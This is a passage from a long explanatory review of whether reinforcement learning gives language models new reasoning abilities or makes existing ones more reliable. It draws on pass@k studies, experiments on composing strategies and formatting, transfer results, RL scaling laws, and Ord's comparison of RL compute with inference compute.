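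No finite number of attempts can show that a model will never solve a problem. If training had left the success rate on those four problems at 1 in 1,000, pass@64 would be about 62%, almost the same as if the model could never solve them, but pass@1,024 would be about 86%. With unlimited attempts, any model would eventually solve every problem, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts a researcher allows.

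### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, appeared in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions that other groups had trained with RL. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. They gave each model up to 128 attempts per problem on most of these benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the AIME and another school contest.

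The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, and its base model had solved all but one of these.

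The researchers concluded that current RL does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. As further evidence, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among its most likely outputs. That check covered only two AIME problems, so it adds little support.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The results are more mixed than the paper's main claim.

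| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 barely changed. In the next 300, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had practised each training problem about 29 times. This looks like overfitting to a small set, which a developer could partly avoid by using more problems. The team also compared six RL algorithms on the same problems, and three finished slightly above the base model on pass@256.

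Yue and colleagues contrast RL with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, so distillation added something the base model lacked. The comparison shows that a small model can learn more from a stronger teacher than from its own attempts. But R1 had itself learned partly by RL, and the comparison doesn't establish where R1's ability came from.

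### Right answers by luck

Large values of k reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would be right at least once on about 64% of problems. Guessing is even more effective on multiple-choice questions, where 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. Base models have an advantage on this measure because they give more varied answers than models trained with reinforcement learning.

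Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had done so in 5 of 6 clear cases and the trained model in 4 of 6. The AIME sample is tiny, but luck doesn't seem to explain most of the base models' successes. Luck also can't explain the crossing in programming, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by accident.

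Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both sound reasoning and the right answer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses that work and points out that judging the reasoning can change which model appears to cover more problems. This is a fair objection to scoring only final answers. But nobody can read thousands of attempts per problem by hand, so in practice another language model would have to judge the reasoning, and its mistakes would affect the result.

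### Training for longer

Another reply is that the models had not trained for long enough. Liu, Diao and colleagues made this case in 2025 with ProRL, a method for prolonged training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and took several measures to keep it exploring. In particular, they penalized drift from a reference copy of the model, as DeepSeek had, but periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. They reported that long training expanded what the model could solve.

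In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then tested ProRL's models with far more attempts per problem: 4,096 or 8,192 in mathematics, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL, which makes their mixed verdict more persuasive. They compared percentages and also sorted the questions by which model had solved them at least once.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model |
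|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. For ProRL's second version the ratio was nearly 4 to 1. For the last model in the table it was 23 to 16, which could easily be chance. But most questions are in the first column, which doesn't show some very large gains in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's model was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every instance.

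The losses and gains were on different kinds of tasks. Of the 48 questions that ProRL's second version newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics. The first version still led at the largest number of attempts on three puzzle tasks, including BoxNet, where the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

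These comparisons probably understate the effect of RL somewhat, because ProRL started from a model that had already been trained to imitate R1, not from a base model in the strict sense. That model had much of what R1 had gained from DeepSeek's RL, which left less for further RL to add.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same 103,000 problems. Supervised training on worked solutions maintained or raised pass@256 on all six mathematics benchmarks. RL lowered it on four and raised it on two, both AIME contests. On Minerva, the RL model solved more problems than the supervised one with one attempt (41% against 36%) but fewer with 256 (55% against 67%). Training on these problems therefore need not reduce coverage, and at least part of the narrowing comes from how RL uses them.

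### Gains where the base model rarely succeeds

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues went some way towards reconciling these results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on about 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts. A second Qwen model trained on the same problems plus 5,000 programming ones. They then gave each model 1,024 attempts per question on six benchmarks. The Qwen model that trained only on mathematics had these results:

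| Benchmark | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@1,024, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

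Across the three trained models, pass@1,024 fell in seven of nine mathematics comparisons. The AIME figures are much less certain than they look, because each contest has only 30 questions. After training, the Qwen model no longer solved two questions from 2024 but solved two more from 2025. Chance could explain these changes. On three of the four questions, one version of the model got one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts and the other got none, while random guessing would produce about one. The fourth is harder to attribute to chance, because the trained model solved it 24 times and the base model never did. The fall on GPQA means very little, because its questions are multiple-choice and can be guessed.

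The BoxNet gain is larger and has no such explanation. The Qwen model that also practised programming did better still, at 67%. Gemma's pass@1,024 on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, so it solved more of the problems at least once but a smaller share of its attempts succeeded. On one problem the original Gemma failed all 1,024 times, while the trained version succeeded 749 times. The team compared one answer from each model. The original's plan delivered one of three boxes, while the trained model's plan delivered all three and included an intermediate move that the puzzle required.

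This result is about as clear a case of new ability as pass@k can provide, and the model had trained only on mathematics. It also fits what ProRL found on the same task. RL seems most likely to expand the range of problems a model can solve on tasks where the base model hardly ever succeeds, and to shrink it slightly where the base model can already solve nearly everything given enough attempts. This is encouraging for the forecasts, which are about problems at the edge of what models can do. But the exploration problem remains, because a developer who trained directly on such problems would rarely see a success to reward. In this experiment, the improvement carried over from problems the model could already sometimes solve.

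RL can also make a model lose an ability it used often. In one CodeContests task, a program must add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After RL training on mathematics and programming, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. The trained model failed 22 CodeContests tasks that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not, even as its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

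### Choosing among known strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain gains and losses with one mechanism. They treat a solution as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and suppose that RL makes a model favour the strategies that worked in training. On a new problem, the model then chooses among the favoured strategies in the same proportions as before. If it carries out every strategy perfectly, its success rate becomes

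$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured and suitable})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured})}$$

Suppose the base model uses algebra in 50% of its attempts at a problem, exhaustive search in 30% and geometry in 20%, and training eliminates geometry while keeping the other two in the same proportion. The success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80) if only search works on the problem, and falls from 20% to zero if only geometry does. With many attempts, pass@k depends mainly on problems whose success rate is around 1 in k, so small shifts in rarely used strategies can raise or lower it substantially. A rise in pass@1,024 therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

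The team looked directly for new methods. For 240 questions, they collected 16 responses from the Qwen base model and 16 from the version trained on mathematics, and had another language model group the responses by method. After training, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that was absent from the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions in turn, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range left to search.

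Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model never uses a method. If it uses one 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of its 16 responses will use it. A second set of 16 base responses would also include some methods missing from the first, so the 12.7% figure overstates how much was new. The drop in variety is better established, and it helps explain why base models gain more from extra attempts.

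### Building a strategy from its parts

The mechanism Cheng and colleagues propose assumes a fixed set of strategies. Testing whether RL can add new ones requires knowing everything the model learned in pre-training, which is impossible with ordinary language models. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols.

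The language has rules for replacing a string of symbols with a single one. For instance, a rule might let the model shorten a word by replacing dff with b. Pre-training used long chains of these single steps, in both directions. In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long word to a target symbol, and it got a reward only if its output had the right format and ended in that symbol. The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

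With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 62.5% of the problems in the easiest group and none in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model could solve problems in those two groups within 16 attempts by combining rules into single moves. For example, if one rule lets ae become c and another lets bc become a, the model could turn bae into a in one move. Pre-training had contained no such combined moves. They became more common after about 5,000 training steps, and by about step 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule moves. By the end, most repeated combinations the model had found earlier.

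The reward would have allowed false moves as well, because nothing checked the individual steps. A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, produced many false moves and stopped improving early. RL avoided most false moves because it also learns from failures. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, each of the four correct attempts has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a false shortcut appears in two of the correct attempts and nine of the wrong ones, its advantages sum to $2 \times 1.73 - 9 \times 0.58 \approx -1.8$, so training discourages it. Imitation would use only the four correct attempts, and the model would learn the shortcut from the two that contain it.

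The result depended heavily on the pre-training text. When shortening steps rarely followed one another in that text, RL never reliably produced the combined moves, even with about as many shortening steps in total as in a successful run. The mix of problems used in RL probably helped too. 60% were easy and the rest were one or two steps too long for the limit, so the mix worked much like a curriculum. Problems in the two hardest test groups were longer than any in the mix.

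Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that it could finish within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in four groups of increasing difficulty. Every one of these solutions used at least one valid combined step. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that it had never seen demonstrated or needed in training.

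This is the best evidence so far that RL can build a procedure that the starting model practically never produces. It is weaker evidence about hard problems in general, because a length limit made these problems hard, and the starting model might have solved many of them step by step with a higher limit. The model learned to compress a method it already knew, which is very different from finding an idea nobody has had. But much expertise in mathematics and programming consists of turning long derivations into single familiar steps.

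### A gain that was partly formatting

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined how a model's internal activity changes during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into features, many of which a person can interpret. They tracked one fixed set of features in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model over 600 training steps on mathematics. The features that grew most were related to layout, such as breaks between steps in a solution and the symbols around formulas.

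The model earned the reward only if its answer was correct and inside a particular marker. Before training, it answered 27.5% of test problems correctly but earned the reward on only 5%, because it usually left out the marker. After training, it answered 30.8% correctly and earned the reward on 17.5%. The rewarded share more than tripled, while the share of correct answers rose by about 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Strengthening the layout features in the original model, without any training, raised the rewarded share to 19.2%.

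When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting improved first, and reasoning improved later and more slowly. Experiments that stop after a few hundred steps may therefore mostly measure better formatting.

In the test closest to pass@k, they took 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematical version of the model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and gave the original model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29, but its average success rate on these problems was already 23.5% per attempt, so they were never far beyond its ability. GSM8K also consists of school word problems, so the result shows what RL does with easy problems but is little evidence of what it does at the limit of a model's ability.

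A comparison with prompting suggests that whether RL adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable depends on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from RL, which reached 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

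### Transfer to subjects that a program can't check

Much of science has no automatic way to check answers, so the scientific forecasts depend partly on whether training on mathematics and programming improves reasoning in other subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that training on programming puzzles improved mathematics, but those two subjects are closely related. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, then tested them on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen improved on 8 and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10.

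| Benchmark | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2% → 46.4% | 36.7% → 32.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
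| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.8% → 29.1% | 61.2% → 60.2% |

On both science benchmarks, Qwen gained 4 to 5 points and Gemma lost 2 to 4. Part of the difference may be that Qwen started as a base model that hadn't been trained to answer questions, whereas Gemma had already had that training. Some of Qwen's gain could therefore be the kind of formatting improvement that Du and colleagues describe. Neither result supports a forecast of large scientific gains from training on mathematics alone. The benchmarks also use questions with known answers, so they don't test whether a model has become better at proposing hypotheses or designing experiments.

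Some of the forgetting looks like a change of habit rather than a loss of knowledge. In one task, the model had to use a tool to request facts about axolotls. The Qwen base model made a single correct request. The trained version made the same request, then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated itself, and the grader marked it wrong. A second error is more worrying for science. The trained model accepted a claim that the magazine *First for Women* had started before another magazine, which the background text dated to the 1840s. The base model rejected the claim.

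Supervised training caused much more forgetting than RL. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same two models to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen on 10. Both scored zero on Science and HaluEval, probably because they no longer answered in a form the grader could read. Yet the same training raised Qwen to 63% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33% after RL, and to 56% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47%. At least on these tests, imitating a stronger model helped a small model more than RL did. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it has to rely more on RL.

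### Reliability can be enough

All these experiments used small models by the standards of the leading companies, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used little training. Cheng's models made about 1.6 million attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Almost all the tasks were self-contained problems that a model answers in one go, whereas Todd's coding forecast is about agents that work for hours, run their own code and respond to what happens. Yue and colleagues suggest that training on this kind of work might produce experience that a base model could never generate alone.

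Even if RL only made rare successes dependable, it could still take a system past human performance. People don't get 1,024 attempts at a contest problem or a software bug, and giving a model that many doesn't help if its user can't tell which attempt is right. So for most purposes, pass@1 is the figure to compare with a person's. Small improvements in the reliability of each step also compound over a long task, as in the earlier example of a 30-step solution, even if the model learns no new method.

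A base model has seen methods from specialists in every field, and no one person knows them all. A model that could reliably use every method it now uses occasionally might well outperform any single expert across a wide range of questions. Barnett's theorem test measures roughly that. Such performance would also be enough for Todd's predictions about coding and researcher-level questions to come true.

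But his more tentative prediction, of first solutions to problems that people had failed to solve, requires the model to have at least a small chance of reaching a solution nobody has written down. The loss of variety after RL could reduce that chance. If a verifier such as Lean can pick out the one correct attempt among thousands, a developer may do better with a model that is less accurate but tries more varied approaches.

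## Measurements of what more training compute buys

The forecasts also depend on how much each extra unit of RL compute improves reliability, and on when the gains run out. Todd allowed for up to about 1,000 times as much RL. Since 2020, researchers have had formulas that predict how a model's error falls as pre-training compute increases. In May 2025 Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, knew of no rigorous equivalent for reasoning models.

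### A curve with a ceiling

Five months later, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) offered one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) to compare ways to run RL and combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many for R1-Zero, though on older and slower chips.

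During training, the model's success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute spent so far, and $R(C)$ is the average share of attempts that succeed. $R_0$ is the success rate before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the success rate would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

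Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 21%, its ceiling is 61%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 GPU-hours and the steepness $B$ is 2. The ceiling and the steepness are close to values that Khatri and colleagues report for ScaleRL, and the other two numbers are invented. After 4,000 hours the model succeeds 41% of the time. After 8,000 hours, $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ is 0.25, so the success rate is $0.21 + 0.40/1.25$, or 53%. It reaches 58.6% after 16,000 hours and 60.4% after 32,000. Doubling the compute from 4,000 hours adds 12 points, but doubling it from 16,000 adds less than 2.

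The researchers tested how well the curve predicted later results. They set aside 1,000 of their roughly 53,000 mathematics problems and, every 100 training steps, gave the model 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run and extended it to 100,000, and the later measurements were close to it. The method also worked for Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, and the researchers use that figure as the margin of error when comparing recipes.

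These predictions are good, but they cover only performance on test problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also saw small-batch runs keep improving on those test problems after their gains on outside benchmarks had stopped, so a smooth curve on familiar problems doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere.

### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling $A$ applies only to one combination of model, data set and recipe, as a change in numerical precision shows most clearly. During training, one group of chips generates the attempts while another updates the model. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the size of each update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. When the team used 32-bit numbers to compute the model's last layer on both groups, the mismatch shrank and the fitted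 ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

In the worked example, a model with a ceiling of 61% reaches 53% after 8,000 hours. With a ceiling of 52%, no amount of compute would get it to 53%. Someone who had measured only the uncorrected recipe might have concluded that RL could improve this model little further, when rounding error was part of what limited it.

Even the 9-point effect depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but Scout did worse. Removing most of the other choices, one at a time, also left the performance ceiling roughly the same and mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

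Other changes raised the ceiling in more predictable ways. Allowing attempts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final success rate. Larger batches had a similar effect. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. So a developer whose model reaches a plateau has several ways to improve it further, but most of them require more compute per attempt.

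For Todd's forecast, this means that 1,000 times as much RL on an unchanged setup would probably waste money. In the worked example, a model that has trained for 4,000 hours gets nearly all its remaining gain from the next eightfold increase in compute. To use 1,000 times as much compute well, a company would also have to change the model, the tasks or the length of the attempts, and the ScaleRL formula can't predict the effect of those changes.

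### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Much of the 2026 work uses a simpler formula without a ceiling:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b \log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, $b$, to the success rate, starting from $R_{\text{ref}}$ at a reference level of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive this law as an approximation to the S-curve before it levels off. They use it because most of their runs ended long before any plateau, leaving too little data to locate a ceiling.

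The approximation is good over a short range and eventually becomes absurd. The following figures compare the curve from the worked example with a straight line that matches its height and slope at 4,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29.0% | 27.1% |
| 4,000 | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 8,000 | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| 32,000 | 60.4% | 82.6% |
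| 128,000 | 61.0% | 110.3% |

Between 2,000 and 8,000 hours, the two laws differ by no more than 2 points, which ordinary noise could hide, but by 32,000 hours they differ by 22 points. A developer with data only from the middle of the curve therefore can't tell whether the next tenfold increase will bring a large gain or almost none.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws by fitting both to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, then training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, scores for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Scores for the model trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, and the S-curve predicted them better. Predictions held up well for mathematics benchmarks but were less reliable for coding and planning, which makes it harder to forecast coding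 ability from curves like these.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a log-linear trend for a commercial model, with pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. It also reports that accuracy rose smoothly on problems outside the training set. The rise in pass@16 suggests that the model didn't become more reliable at the expense of variety, at least on the training problems. But the number of steps is a poor measure of compute, because the compute per step must have varied. Meta penalized long reasoning during training, and on some tests the model's answers became longer, then much shorter, then longer again.

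A third formula applies a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and found that

$$\log L = -k \log C + E$$

where $L$ is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and $k$ and $E$ depend on the model's size. If $k$ were 0.1, a tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the errors, and halving them would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much compute. The success rate can never exceed 100% under this law, but nothing stops it from getting arbitrarily close. Larger models had a higher $k$, though the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters.

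The published tests of these laws on language models cover short distances:

| Work | Law | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | S-curve | First 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours (2 times) |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | S-curve | First 16,000 GPU-hours | Up to 45,000 GPU-hours (2.8 times) |
| Cheng and colleagues | S-curve and log-linear | First 200 steps | Up to step 350 (nearly 2 times) |
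| Tan and colleagues | Log-linear in the error rate | Models up to 32B | A 72B model (2.25 times the size) |

Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable extrapolation over a factor of up to 100. It measures performance in Elo, a chess rating system with no maximum, so a straight line doesn't reach a limit as it does with percentages. The forecasts about coding and science concerned language models and factors of 100 to 1,000 or more, with percentages as the main evidence, and none of these scaling laws has passed a test of that size.

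### More human data makes RL more productive

Shen and colleagues also measured how pre-training affects the gains from RL. They used chess because a computer can verify every move and small models can learn it with little compute. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, then trained them on written-out lines of play, and finally trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if it got every move of the solution right.

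Models that predicted human games better before RL also solved more puzzles after it, and the relationship became closer as RL compute increased. With more pre-training data, each tenfold increase in RL compute also produced a larger gain. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens into a pre-training run on mostly mathematical text.

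These results support the objection that RL depends on human data through its base model. They also suggest that a developer with little compute should use nearly all of it for pre-training, because RL on a weak model achieves little. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. The team's fitted law gives a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million.

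Those percentages are not a direct guide to commercial models, because the law covers total budgets of up to $10^{21}$ operations and the largest training runs in 2025 already used more than $10^{26}$. The best division of compute between pre-training and RL also depends on the goal. In the larger chess models, RL raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@16, and extra pre-training often improved pass@16 more than RL did.

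The supply of problems may limit training less than it seems to. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of practice fixed and varied how often the model practised each problem. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit. A company with a fixed collection of problems could therefore use perhaps 25 times as much compute before it needed new ones, a useful increase but well short of 1,000 times.

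### The price of RL in units of thinking time

In November 2025 Ord compared the effect of more RL training with that of letting a trained model think longer, using two graphs of AIME accuracy from OpenAI's introduction of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Ord concluded that RL brings about half as much improvement per tenfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many factors of ten. If multiplying inference compute by $k$ gives a certain gain, the same gain from RL requires

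$$k_{\text{RL}} = k^{\,s_{\text{inference}}/s_{\text{RL}}}$$

where each $s$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. With a slope ratio of 2, a gain that takes 100 times as much inference takes $100^2$, or 10,000, times as much RL. A gain worth 3 times as much inference takes about 10 times as much RL.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. A rise from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute. A later OpenAI graph shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000 times across o1 and o3, which implies about 7,400 times. All these figures lead to a similar conclusion, but a small error in reading the slope can change the estimate considerably.

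Ord also compared how many tokens successive models needed. OpenAI trained o3 with about 10 times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matched o1's results with roughly a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord noted that this would fit the rule if OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold again, but he had no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the second comparison is weak evidence.

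He believes RL has so far helped mainly by making longer reasoning useful. He had earlier compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the previous Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher when both models' outputs were the same length, and gained another 28 points when it wrote up to 30 times as much. The corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 points on a mock AIME.

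This division is useful for understanding costs, since the user pays for longer reasoning with every question, but it explains the cause of the improvement less well. A base model that writes 30 times as much doesn't gain 28 points, because it hasn't learned to check its work and change course. The larger part of the gain needs both RL and extra tokens, so crediting that part entirely to the tokens understates the effect of RL.

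### Why cheap scaling ends

Ord's argument about the future depends on how RL compares with pre-training in size. Count the cost of pre-training as 1 unit. If RL costs 0.01, total training costs 1.01. Ten times as much RL brings the total to only 1.1, so the developer gets the whole benefit for about 9% more money. That cannot last:

| RL compute, with pre-training as 1 | Total training compute | Total after 10 times as much RL | Increase in the total |
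|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same ratio by November. He estimated that the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase was not feasible. He expected 10 or 100 times as much RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which further gains from RL would no longer be cheap.

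Ord also estimated how much more RL would match the gain from a full GPT generation, which had typically meant 100 times as much pre-training. Two earlier studies, one based on board games, suggest that this increase has about the same effect as using 1,000 times as much inference. By his rule, that corresponds to 1,000,000 times as much RL. This is his weakest estimate, because it combines two rough conversion rates and applies both far beyond the range where anyone has measured them.

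By Ord's figures, a company could still save money by scaling RL past the point where it equals pre-training. From that point, ten times as much RL multiplies the training bill by 5.5, but by his rule it lets the model reach the same performance with a third of the tokens. If the company spends $T$ on training the model before this increase and would spend $D$ on running it over its lifetime, the extra RL costs $4.5T$ and saves about $0.67D$. It therefore saves money overall if $D$ is more than about 7 times $T$. Ord says that leading companies already spend more on running models than on training them, but he doesn't say how much more.

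### How far to trust the exchange rate

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra thinking is often a better use of compute than extra RL. But it doubted the figure of 10,000, because that number comes from a few points read from graphs without numbers on the compute axis. The only public RL training curves Ord found for OpenAI's models also measure performance on just one contest, the AIME.

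Contest scores also can't go above 100%, so any method looks less effective as a model nears the top, and a 10-point gain may represent very different amounts of ability at different points on the scale. This weakens Ord's comparison less than it might seem, because both of OpenAI's graphs use the same scale and cover mainly its middle. It is a bigger problem for extending the trend, because a model that scores 88% on the AIME can gain at most 12 more points there, however much it improves at other work.

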